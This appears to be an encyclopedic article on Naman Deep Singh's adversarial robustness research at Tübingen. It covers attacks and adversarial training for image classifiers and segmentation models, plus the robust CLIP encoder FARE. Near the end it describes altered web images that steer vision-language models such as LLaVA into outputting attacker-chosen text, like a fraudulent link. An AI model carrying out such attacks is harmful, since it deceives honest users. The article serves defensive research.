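# Naman Deep Singh and adversarial robustness research in Matthias Hein's group at Tübingen

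## Career, research group and the basic ideas of adversarial robustness

Naman Deep Singh is a machine learning researcher in Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen in Germany. He works on adversarial robustness, the study of how well a model performs on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Most of his papers concern image classifiers, segmentation models (which label every pixel) and the image encoders that let language models process pictures. Since 2025 he has also worked on unlearning, which means removing chosen information from a trained language model.

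*Unlearning That Lasts* by Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) is the latest evidence of his post. The version of 24 November 2026 lists his affiliations as the University of Tübingen and the Tübingen AI Center, a machine learning research centre. There is no public sign of a finished doctoral thesis or a new employer.

The University of Tübingen's profile *Naman-Deep Singh* describes his interest as "making large-scale machine learning models safe and robust". Apart from this stated research aim, Singh has made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or governance.

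### Education and earlier work

Singh took a master's degree in machine learning at the University of Tübingen. The alumni list of Hein's group there includes him among the former master's students and gives his first position afterwards as a doctoral place in the same group. It does not include him among the researchers who have left. The university gives no dates for the master's degree or the doctorate. His first paper with the group, on attacks that change only a few pixels, appeared in 2020. The International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a doctoral school in Tübingen and Stuttgart, supports him, according to the acknowledgements in the unlearning paper.

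The computer science bibliography dblp lists two older papers under *Naman D. Singh*, one from 2018 and one from 2019, both with Abhinav Dhall. Singh and Dhall wrote the first, *Clustering and Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Singh and Dhall, 2018), at the Indian Institute of Technology Ropar in Punjab. It is fairly safe to infer that this is the same Singh, because the user name in the paper's contact address matches the GitHub account nmndeep, which holds the code for his 2023 and 2024 papers. The affiliation does not show that he took a degree in Ropar.

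The 2018 paper deals with data in which one class is rare, as fraud is among insurance claims. A classifier can score well on such data by neglecting the rare class. Singh and Dhall group the rare examples into clusters and create artificial examples around each one, no farther from it in any feature than the cluster's centre is. Their method had the best F-score, which combines precision and recall, on four of six two-class datasets, but on car insurance fraud it came last of the four resampling methods. The paper also contains an error, since it describes creating fewer new points for examples far from the centre, while its formula produces more. The 2019 paper, *Domain adaptation based topic modeling techniques for engagement estimation in the wild* by Kaur, Ghosh and colleagues, is about estimating how engaged students are during online courses and, like the 2018 paper, does not deal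 with attacks on models.

### Matthias Hein's group

The University of Tübingen's profile *Matthias Hein* describes him as Bosch endowed Professor of Machine Learning and coordinator of the international master's programme in machine learning, the subject of Singh's degree. Hein has received the German Pattern Recognition Award, a Starting Grant from the European Research Council and best paper awards at three conferences. His group wants models that withstand manipulation, detect inputs unlike their training data and make decisions people can explain.

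Singh's work builds on three of the group's earlier tools. Square Attack (2020) fools a classifier using only its output scores. AutoAttack, also from 2020, combines Square Attack with three other attacks into a fixed test. The group describes the paper that introduced AutoAttack as the fifth most influential at that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference, but does not say how influence was measured. RobustBench is a public benchmark with a leaderboard and downloadable robust models, and Hein's group is part of the team that maintains it.

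Francesco Croce is the most frequent collaborator. He wrote AutoAttack with Hein, left the group in 2023, and is now an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland. His doctoral thesis won Tübingen's prize for the best computer science thesis and a 2024 award from the German Association for Pattern Recognition. Christian Schlarmann, who like Singh went from master's student to doctoral candidate in the group, led its work on robust encoders for vision-language models. Maximilian Müller, also a doctoral student with Hein, is second author of the unlearning paper. Amit Peleg, who also has IMPRS-IS support, led a 2025 paper with Singh on how well models handle the way words combine in a caption. Peleg joined the unlearning paper's author list after its first version.

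Public money funds much of this research. In the unlearning paper, Singh and colleagues thank the German Research Foundation (DFG), the federal research ministry (through the Tübingen AI Center) and the Carl Zeiss Foundation, whose project is on safe machine learning in healthcare. They also thank the funder Open Philanthropy and ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

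An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, the paper that began Singh's work with the group, write the attacker's task as follows. A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns one score $f_r(x)$ for each class $r$; its answer is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, the attacker wants a change $\delta$ such that

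$$\arg\max_r f_r(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad x+\delta \in \mathcal{S}, \qquad \delta \in \mathcal{T}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of valid inputs (for images, those with every colour value between 0 and 1) and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack has to make the model output one particular class.

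The set $\mathcal{T}$ is the core of the threat model, a term Croce and colleagues also use to cover the attacker's goal and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

Without a limit on $\delta$, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers usually set the limit with an $\ell_p$ norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and $\ell_0$ is the number of values changed.

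An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 is standard for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 116 to 124, a difference that people can hardly see. But the attacker may change all the values in an image at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values.

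Such small steps can work largely because an image has so many colour values. Suppose a classifier's score were a weighted sum of all these values, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001. Random noise of size 4/255 would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.006. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can make every step push the score in the same direction, which moves it by 2.36, nearly 400 times as far. Real networks are more complex, but for small changes to the input they often behave roughly like a weighted sum.

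The norms describe quite different attackers. The table compares two changes to the same image with the radii that *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used in its tests.

| Norm | Every value moves by 4/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 | Radius in the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.016 | 1 | 0.016 (4/255) |
| $\ell_2$ | 6.1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\ell_1$ | 2,361 | 1 | 75 |

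The first change is within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but far outside the other two, and the second is the reverse. So a model that withstands every change of one kind may never have been exposed to the other, and in practice robustness in one norm often doesn't carry over to another. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its norm and radius are given.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train the model on attacks. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is high when the model is wrong. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, puts an attacker inside the loop:

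$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the inner part searches for the change within radius $\epsilon_p$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed images. Earlier changes become less effective as the model is updated, so the search is repeated for every batch of images until training ends.

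Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly off, because the attack climbs the loss. In the $\ell_\infty$ case one step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}$ shows whether making each colour value brighter or darker would raise the loss. PGD moves every value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then projects any value that has gone beyond the radius back to the limit. With steps of 2 on the 255 scale, a red value of 120 might go to 122 and then 124. A third step would take it to 126, and the projection would return it to 124. PGD also clips all values to the valid range.

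PGD depends on a well-chosen step size. Croce and Hein's variant, APGD, adjusts the step size automatically during the attack, and Singh and his co-authors train with it. Each attack step in adversarial training takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the two steps used in the 2023 ImageNet paper roughly triple the total. Models also usually lose some clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified images.

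### Why weak attacks make models look robust

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under attack. Measuring it exactly would require knowing, for each image, whether *any* allowed change leads to an error. An attack that finds such a change shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

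If a quick attack makes a model misclassify 400 of 1,000 images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a longer attack succeeds on those 400 and 150 more, this limit falls to 45%, although the model is unchanged. Researchers who propose a new defence have little incentive to run the longer attack. Some defences also flatten or scramble the gradient, by design or by accident, so that PGD gets no useful direction even though damaging changes still exist close to the original image.

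The group developed AutoAttack to address this problem. It combines four attacks that fail in different ways, and an image counts as robust only if none of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which can become nearly flat when a model is very confident. The other uses a loss that does not change when all the scores are scaled up. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradient, so scrambling the gradient does not protect against it. None of the four needs tuning for the model under test, which removes one easy way for researchers to test their own defence too leniently.

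When Hein's group at the University of Tübingen introduced AutoAttack, it ran the attack on more than 40 defended models and reports finding lower robustness than the original evaluation every time. This is good evidence that published robustness figures were too high, and the same concern led to RobustBench. For ImageNet, RobustBench specifies 5,000 validation images so that different papers use the same test set. However, withstanding AutoAttack does not prove that a model is robust to other attacks. AutoAttack also covers only some norms. Croce and colleagues point out that PGD gives accurate estimates for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ but not for limits on the number of changed pixels, where each pixel is either changed or left alone and gradients are a poor guide to which ones to change.

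### CLIP and vision-language models

The classifiers described so far assign each image to a class from a fixed list. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, instead has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained the two together on hundreds of millions of captioned images, so that the embeddings of a matching image and text point in nearly the same direction and those of mismatched pairs do not.

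This makes zero-shot classification possible. To tell cats from dogs, one encodes the picture and the sentences "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then picks the sentence whose embedding is closer to the picture's. CLIP needs no further training for the new task, and the list of classes can change at any time.

CLIP's image encoder also processes the images in many vision-language models, which are usually language models that accept images as well as text. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, passes the image through the encoder and converts the result into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors along with the user's question and generates an answer.

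The language model gets all its information about the picture through the encoder. An attacker who can shift the embedding by changing the picture by a few brightness steps can therefore alter the answer without changing the question or the language model. Many systems use the same public encoder and so share its weakness. To repair it, developers can swap in a robust encoder and leave the language model as it is, provided the new encoder produces nearly the same embeddings as the original on clean images. Schlarmann, Singh, Croce and Hein took this approach in 2024.

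## Attacks and robust training for image models, 2020 to 2024

### Attacks on a few pixels

Singh's first paper with Hein's group, *Sparse-RS*, came out in 2020 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. It is about attacks that change only a small part of an image, but by any amount. Croce and colleagues considered changes to a limited number of single pixels, a square patch and a frame around the edge. Their attack uses random search instead of gradients and needs only the model's scores.

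In the single-pixel version, the attack picks $k$ pixels at random and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others, colours the new ones at random and queries the model. It keeps the swap only if this reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The attack swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

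The attack could make 10,000 queries and change 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels. Within these limits, it raised the error rate of two normally trained ImageNet classifiers to 98.2% (VGG) and 95.8% (ResNet-50). The best white-box attack in the same comparison reached 87.0% and 81.2%. The white-box attack did better with patches. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels fooled VGG on 98.3% of images when the attack used gradients and on 87.8% when it used scores alone.

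The results also showed that some existing defences were less robust than earlier attacks had suggested. One model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, had been adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ changes, which usually alter every pixel slightly, but never against changes to a few pixels. When the attack changed 24 pixels, the model's robust accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 31.3% under the strongest earlier attack. Two classifiers for handwritten digits were thought to withstand several kinds of attack, including changes to 12 pixels, but they had only been tested against attacks that were too weak. Under the new attack, their robust accuracy fell from 69% to 45% and from 77% to 49%, though on only 100 test images.

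Training against such attacks helps. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), the best method gave CIFAR-10 models robust accuracies between 58.9% and 78.6% when the attacker could change 20 pixels. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020 because the attacks and the pixel limit differ.

### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

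By 2023, most research on adversarial training had used small images and variants of ResNet, an older convolutional network. Researchers knew much less about ImageNet, and they disagreed about whether vision transformers (ViTs) are more robust than convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A ViT cuts the image into patches and uses attention to share information between all of them. Tang and colleagues had found in 2022 that transformers cope better with unfamiliar attacks, but only on small datasets. Bai and colleagues had argued in 2021 that the two are about equally robust if their size and training are similar.

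*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, to which Singh and Croce contributed equally, appeared at NeurIPS 2023. Singh and colleagues compared ViT with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and with a hybrid that processes patches as a ViT does but uses convolutions instead of attention. They trained the models only against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255 but also tested them against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks.

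Both ViT and ConvNeXt begin with a "patch stem", a layer that divides the image into separate squares (16 by 16 pixels in ViT, 4 by 4 in ConvNeXt) and turns each into a list of numbers. Singh and colleagues replaced this layer with a convolutional stem, which others had already used to make the normal training of ViTs more stable. In the smallest ConvNeXt (ConvNeXt-T), the new stem has two convolutional layers with filters of 3 by 3 pixels. Each layer halves the image's width and height, so the rest of the network receives an input of the same size as before. The filters overlap, so information from neighbouring squares mixes from the start. The stem adds 2.9% to the computation and 0.1% to the number of parameters.

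### Starting from a normally trained model

Singh and colleagues' other main change was to start adversarial training from a model that had already learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training on ImageNet is unstable when it begins from random parameters, and some runs fail completely. A normally trained model has no useful robustness, but its low loss on clean images helps in the first stages of adversarial training. No such models existed with the new stem, so the researchers took public models, gave them the new stem with random parameters, and trained them normally for another 50 to 100 epochs (passes through the training images).

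Starting from a normally trained model also made heavy augmentation usable. Augmentation randomly alters the training images so that the model sees more variety. Heavy augmentation includes blending two photographs, pasting part of one into another and erasing rectangles. It is standard in normal training but had caused trouble in adversarial training. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), got better results with weak augmentation, and their ConvNeXt training diverged with heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues also saw ConvNeXt fail with heavy augmentation from a random start. They could use it from the first epoch when they started from a normally trained model, even for small models.

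The table gives their results for ConvNeXt-T. Each row adds one change to the row above, and each cell gives the per cent accuracy with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem. The radii are 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 75 for $\ell_1$.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ (trained) | $\ell_2$ (unseen) | $\ell_1$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0 / 64.2 | 37.1 / 37.6 | 28.9 / 40.2 | 8.8 / 18.6 |
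| Start from a normally trained model | 69.4 / 69.1 | 41.6 / 42.2 | 42.4 / 42.4 | 18.9 / 19.7 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 / 69.1 | 46.5 / 47.5 | 38.1 / 47.8 | 14.9 / 24.6 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4 / 72.7 | 48.6 / 49.5 | 38.0 / 48.4 | 14.9 / 24.5 |

In basic training, the stem adds only half a point of robustness against the $\ell_\infty$ attacks that the model trains against, but 11.3 points against $\ell_2$ attacks and 9.8 against $\ell_1$. Nearly all of the gain in $\ell_\infty$ robustness, from 37.1% to 49.5%, comes from changes to the training. Better initialization adds 4.6 points, heavy augmentation 5.3 and the longer schedule 2.0.

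The new stem's benefit depends on how the model is trained and on its size. With a normally trained start, as the second row shows, the patch-stem model catches up completely on $\ell_2$ and almost completely on $\ell_1$. Heavy augmentation then reopens the gap, because it lowers the patch-stem model's robustness to unseen attacks and raises that of the model with the new stem. In the larger ConvNeXt-B, after 50 epochs of the improved training, the new stem added 1.5 points against $\ell_2$ attacks, 1.1 against $\ell_1$, and practically nothing against $\ell_\infty$. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps against unseen attacks, but their tests of other designs give a partial clue. In those tests, $\ell_2$ robustness rose from 38.8% to 44.2% and then to 47.8% as the first layer's filters shrank from 7 by 7 pixels to 5 by 5 and then to 3 by 3. The difference between the 5 by 5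 and 3 by 3 versions became negligible, however, once both started from well-trained normal models.

### Results of the full recipe

The best small model, ConvNeXt-T with the new stem, reached 50.2% robust accuracy, and the best large one, ConvNeXt-B with the new stem, reached 56.3%. Both figures are for AutoAttack at 4/255 on RobustBench's 5,000 images at 224 by 224 resolution. Both models were trained with three attack steps, the small one for 300 epochs and the large one for 250. With two steps, which Singh and colleagues consider the better compromise, the figures are 49.5% and 56.1%.

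The small model beat the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal by 5.8 points. The earlier model was trained with a single attack step, but this explains little of the gap, since going from one step to two added only 1.1 points in a direct test. Training compute is harder to compare. Singh and colleagues point out that 50 epochs of their method take less compute than the earlier model's 110 and already give a better result (47.5% against 44.4%). If a normal epoch takes one unit of compute, their 50 epochs take 150 units and the earlier model's 110 take 220. But the 100 preparatory epochs of normal training raise their total to 250, not counting the training of the public model they started from.

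For large models, the paper reports a gain of 2.8 points over the previous best, a ViT-B with 53.5%. That comparison omits work published at about the same time by Liu and colleagues, whose Swin-B, a transformer with some features of convolutional networks, reached 56.16%. The paper's model beats the Swin-B by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000. Its lead is larger on $\ell_2$ attacks (49.4% against 47.9%), but the Swin-B is slightly ahead on $\ell_1$ attacks.

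Neither ConvNeXt nor ViT was more robust against all three types of attack. After 250 epochs of two-step training with the new stem, ConvNeXt-B had 56.1% robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared with 54.7% for ViT-B. ViT-B led by 56.3% to 49.1% against $\ell_2$ attacks and by 32.1% to 23.3% against $\ell_1$ attacks. ConvNeXt is therefore the better choice if attackers are known to make small changes across the whole image, as in $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but there is reason to prefer ViT if the type of attack is uncertain.

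Singh and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-B on images of 256 by 256 pixels, larger than those it had trained on, and its robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The increase is surprising because the larger images give an attacker about 30% more values to change. At a radius of 8/255 the gain was smaller, and above 256 pixels it became a loss. They also trained their finished models for another 25 epochs at 8/255. The best one reached 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for the best earlier model, which had trained at that radius from scratch. FARE, the group's later method for CLIP, is also based on short robust fine-tuning of a good existing model.

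The study covers only a few architectures, which Singh and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources, and it leaves out Swin, which turned out to be the strongest competitor. All the training used $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Robustness under other norms also improved, but the best small model still misclassifies three quarters of images under $\ell_1$ attack. The work took about 20,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, so few university groups could repeat it in full.

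### Attacking a label for every pixel

Singh and colleagues suggested that robust ImageNet models could also help with other tasks. In parallel, the same three researchers tried this for segmentation, where a model labels each pixel as, for example, road, sky or person (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023). Their paper, *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, appeared at the ECCV conference in 2024. They first had to work on the attacks, because fooling a classifier takes only one changed decision, while in segmentation one altered image has to change 100,000 or more at once.

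The usual cross-entropy loss is badly suited to attacking segmentation models because it gives the most weight to pixels that the attack has already flipped. For each pixel, the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score is $p_y - 1$. The derivative therefore has magnitude 0.99 for a flipped pixel with $p_y = 0.01$, but only 0.1 for a pixel that the model still labels correctly with $p_y = 0.9$.

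Croce, Singh and Hein built their attack, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), from three losses that avoid this problem:

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. It has an upper limit, and its gradient goes to zero as $p_y$ does, so flipped pixels drop out gradually. In ordinary image classification this would be a defect, because the attack could not get started on an image that the model gets confidently wrong in the first place.
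- Masked cross-entropy counts only the pixels that the model still gets right. The drawback is that flipped pixels, once ignored, can flip back.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

The balanced loss is meant to lower mean intersection over union (mIoU), which researchers use alongside pixel accuracy to score segmentation. To compute mIoU, they divide the number of correctly labelled pixels in each class by the number that either belong to the class or are assigned to it by the model, then average over the classes. Because mIoU depends on all test images together, an attack can't optimise it one image at a time. But mIoU can never exceed the average accuracy per class, which the balanced loss pushes down.

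SEA runs APGD for 300 steps with each loss and keeps the most damaging result. Each run starts at twice the allowed radius, then drops to 1.5 times the radius and finally to the radius itself, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The table compares pixel accuracy under SEA with pixel accuracy under CosPGD and SegPGD, the best earlier attacks, on Pascal-VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. DDC-AT is an earlier defence, and the other model is one of the robust models Croce, Singh and Hein trained at 4/255.

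| Model and radius | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| New robust model, 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| New robust model, 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| New robust model, 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

SEA's largest reductions across all models tested were 28.5 points compared with CosPGD and 17.2 compared with SegPGD, both well beyond the radius used in training, as the table shows. At 4/255 the three attacks give nearly the same results, and DDC-AT was already close to zero under SegPGD. SEA also makes 900 steps in total, while the older attacks made 300. The extra steps do not explain the new losses' success, since at 300 steps the best of them gave a lower pixel accuracy than both older attacks in 15 of 18 cases and tied in the other three. SEA has no counterpart to the black-box Square Attack in AutoAttack, so it could overestimate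 the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

### Cheaper training for segmentation

Adversarial training with five attack steps takes about six times as much computation as normal training, and segmentation models need many steps and epochs to become robust at all. A segmentation model usually consists of a backbone, which is an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and a new part that produces the labels. In their method, PIR-AT, Croce, Singh and Hein changed only the starting point, using a robust ImageNet classifier as the backbone instead of a normal one. The ImageNet study had also changed only the starting point, but it started from a normally trained classifier.

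On Pascal-VOC, a model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, trained for 50 epochs with two attack steps, reached 86.7% pixel accuracy under SEA at 4/255 when it started from a robust backbone, but only 2.6% from a normal one. The normal start needed 300 epochs to reach 86.5%, which is the basis for the claim that a robust start cuts training compute by a factor of six. On ADE20K, a harder dataset with many more classes, 32 epochs from a robust start gave 56.2% and 128 epochs from a normal start gave 52.2%, both with five attack steps. The savings exclude the compute used to train the robust classifier, which is fair as long as someone else has already published one.

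On Pascal-VOC, robust training lowered clean pixel accuracy only slightly, from 93.4% with normal training to 92.7%. The results on ADE20K look weaker. The main model classified 55.5% of pixels correctly under attack at 4/255, but its mIoU was only 17.2%, down from 31.7% on clean images. Pixel accuracy can stay high when a model gets large, common regions such as sky and walls right but misses most of the rarer objects. Still, Croce, Singh and Hein knew of no earlier robust models for ADE20K, and they published theirs along with the code.

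### ImageNet robustness in 2026

The ImageNet results of 2023 are no longer the best. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel examined all 30 models on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard in July 2026. The top model's robust accuracy at 4/255 is 62.1%, about six points higher than that of Singh's ConvNeXt-B, and its clean accuracy is 78.8%. It is a large Swin transformer that was already robust, modified with a method that Amini and colleagues introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). The method is applied after training and suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average values.

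The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting ImageNet classifiers. The best listed model still misclassifies 38% of images when they are altered in ways that people can hardly see.

Robust models also remain less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each one with a normally trained model of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet. He reports that Singh's ConvNeXt-B comes closest to the median standard model, at 1.02 points below it, but this must be a mistake. The median is 82.5%, so the model would need a clean accuracy of about 81.5%, but Singh and colleagues measured between 75% and 78%, depending on training and resolution.

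Singh's models came close to the top in a more recent test by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports AutoAttack results on 1,000 ImageNet images. The ConvNeXt-B with the convolutional stem reached 58.5% and a larger version, ConvNeXt-L, reached 60.5%, while the best model, a Swin-L, reached 62.3%. The study did not include the MeanSparse models. ConvNeXt-B scores higher here than in the 2023 paper because the images differ from RobustBench's 5,000. With 1,000 images, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

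In that study, Reznik and colleagues mainly examined whether robust models categorise images as people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed, for instance one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be near 50%, because each choice matched only one classifier in the pair, but any one of the four could have done much better than the rest.

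Seventeen other robust models, six of them Singh's, give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. Their agreement with people averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between people. Among these models, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement. The pictures lie far outside the 4/255 neighbourhoods of real photographs in which the models were trained to be stable, and adversarial training does not directly constrain where the boundaries between categories fall at that distance.

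## Robust CLIP encoders for vision-language models, 2024 to 2026

### One encoder behind many models

The segmentation study had shown that a backbone's robustness can carry over to a new task. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks also carries over from CLIP's image encoder to the vision-language models that use it.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this with LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two open models with different language models and different connections to CLIP. They altered photographs by at most 4/255 to ruin one model's captions, then gave the same pictures to the other model. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. Pictures made to fool OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's score from about 115 to 25.5, and pictures made to fool LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from about 80 to 8.3. An attacker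 who knows only that a model uses CLIP can therefore prepare the attack on a different CLIP-based model. The same pictures did little damage to models with a robust encoder, but they had not been designed to fool one.

The paper appeared at ICML 2024, with Schlarmann and Singh as equal contributors. It focuses mainly on targeted attacks by third parties. In such an attack, someone posts a slightly altered picture on the web, and when an honest user asks a model about it, the model outputs text the attacker chose, such as a link to a fraudulent site.

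### TeCoA and two objections to it

One method for making CLIP's image encoder robust already existed. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues had published it in 2023 under the name TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). TeCoA treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet. The score of class $k$ is the cosine similarity between the image embedding $\phi(x)$ and the embedding $\psi(t_k)$ of the class's text, and training applies the cross-entropy loss to these scores:

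$$f_k(\phi,x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(\phi,x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(\phi,x)}}.$$

Adversarial training with this loss updates the image encoder and leaves the text encoder alone.

Schlarmann and colleagues object that this loss uses only the texts of the ImageNet classes. It doesn't preserve how image embeddings relate to other texts, so fine-tuning can badly distort CLIP's handling of anything outside those classes. On a dataset of car models, TeCoA training at 4/255 cut zero-shot accuracy on clean images from 77.9% to 37.9%.

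They also object that cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, so the encoder could double or halve that length without changing the loss. But LLaVA and similar models use the embeddings without rescaling them, and their developers trained the connecting layers on the lengths that CLIP originally produced. Retraining those layers would fix this problem, but not the distortion of other classes.

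### The FARE loss

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither texts nor labels. Its loss for an image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original, frozen CLIP encoder, and $\phi$ is the copy being trained. The attacker chooses an altered image $z$ within radius $\epsilon$ of the clean image $x$. The loss is the squared distance between $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$. Since the attacker could choose $z=x$, a low loss also means that the two encoders nearly agree on the clean image. This single term therefore trains for both robustness and compatibility with existing models, and it constrains the embedding's length as well as its direction.

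Theorem 3.1 in the paper connects this distance to zero-shot classification. For the fine-tuned encoder $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ and any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2.$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away from it, the cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.1. The proof first scales both image embeddings to length one. The change in cosine similarity cannot exceed the distance between the scaled embeddings, which is at most the right-hand side by the triangle inequality. The bound holds for any two vectors, so it also applies to an altered image whose embedding stays close to the original embedding of the clean image.

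The theorem does not limit how far an attack can move the embedding. Training reduces that distance on ImageNet images under PGD, but only experiments can show how small it stays on other images or under stronger attacks.

The theorem also does not cover vision-language models, so the evidence that FARE works in LLaVA is experimental. CLIP's vision transformer produces one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector. FARE's loss uses only the summary vector, while LLaVA uses all the vectors and takes them from the second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues left the patch vectors out of the loss because including them took more memory and computation and brought no improvement.

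They fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet without labels for two epochs, with 10 PGD steps per batch. They estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training, which went through 400 million images 32 times. The estimate is plausible, since two epochs are about 2.6 million images and the attack multiplies the compute for each one by roughly 11. They trained one version at 2/255 (FARE-2) and one at 4/255 (FARE-4), and trained TeCoA in the same way for comparison. In trial runs with a smaller encoder, a higher learning rate raised robustness on ImageNet by about five points but lowered clean accuracy on other datasets by about four, so they chose the lower rate.

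### Results in LLaVA

To test the encoders, Schlarmann and colleagues put each one into LLaVA-1.5 and changed nothing else. The table gives averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. These averages combine CIDEr scores with accuracies, so they are useful only for comparing encoders.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
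| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

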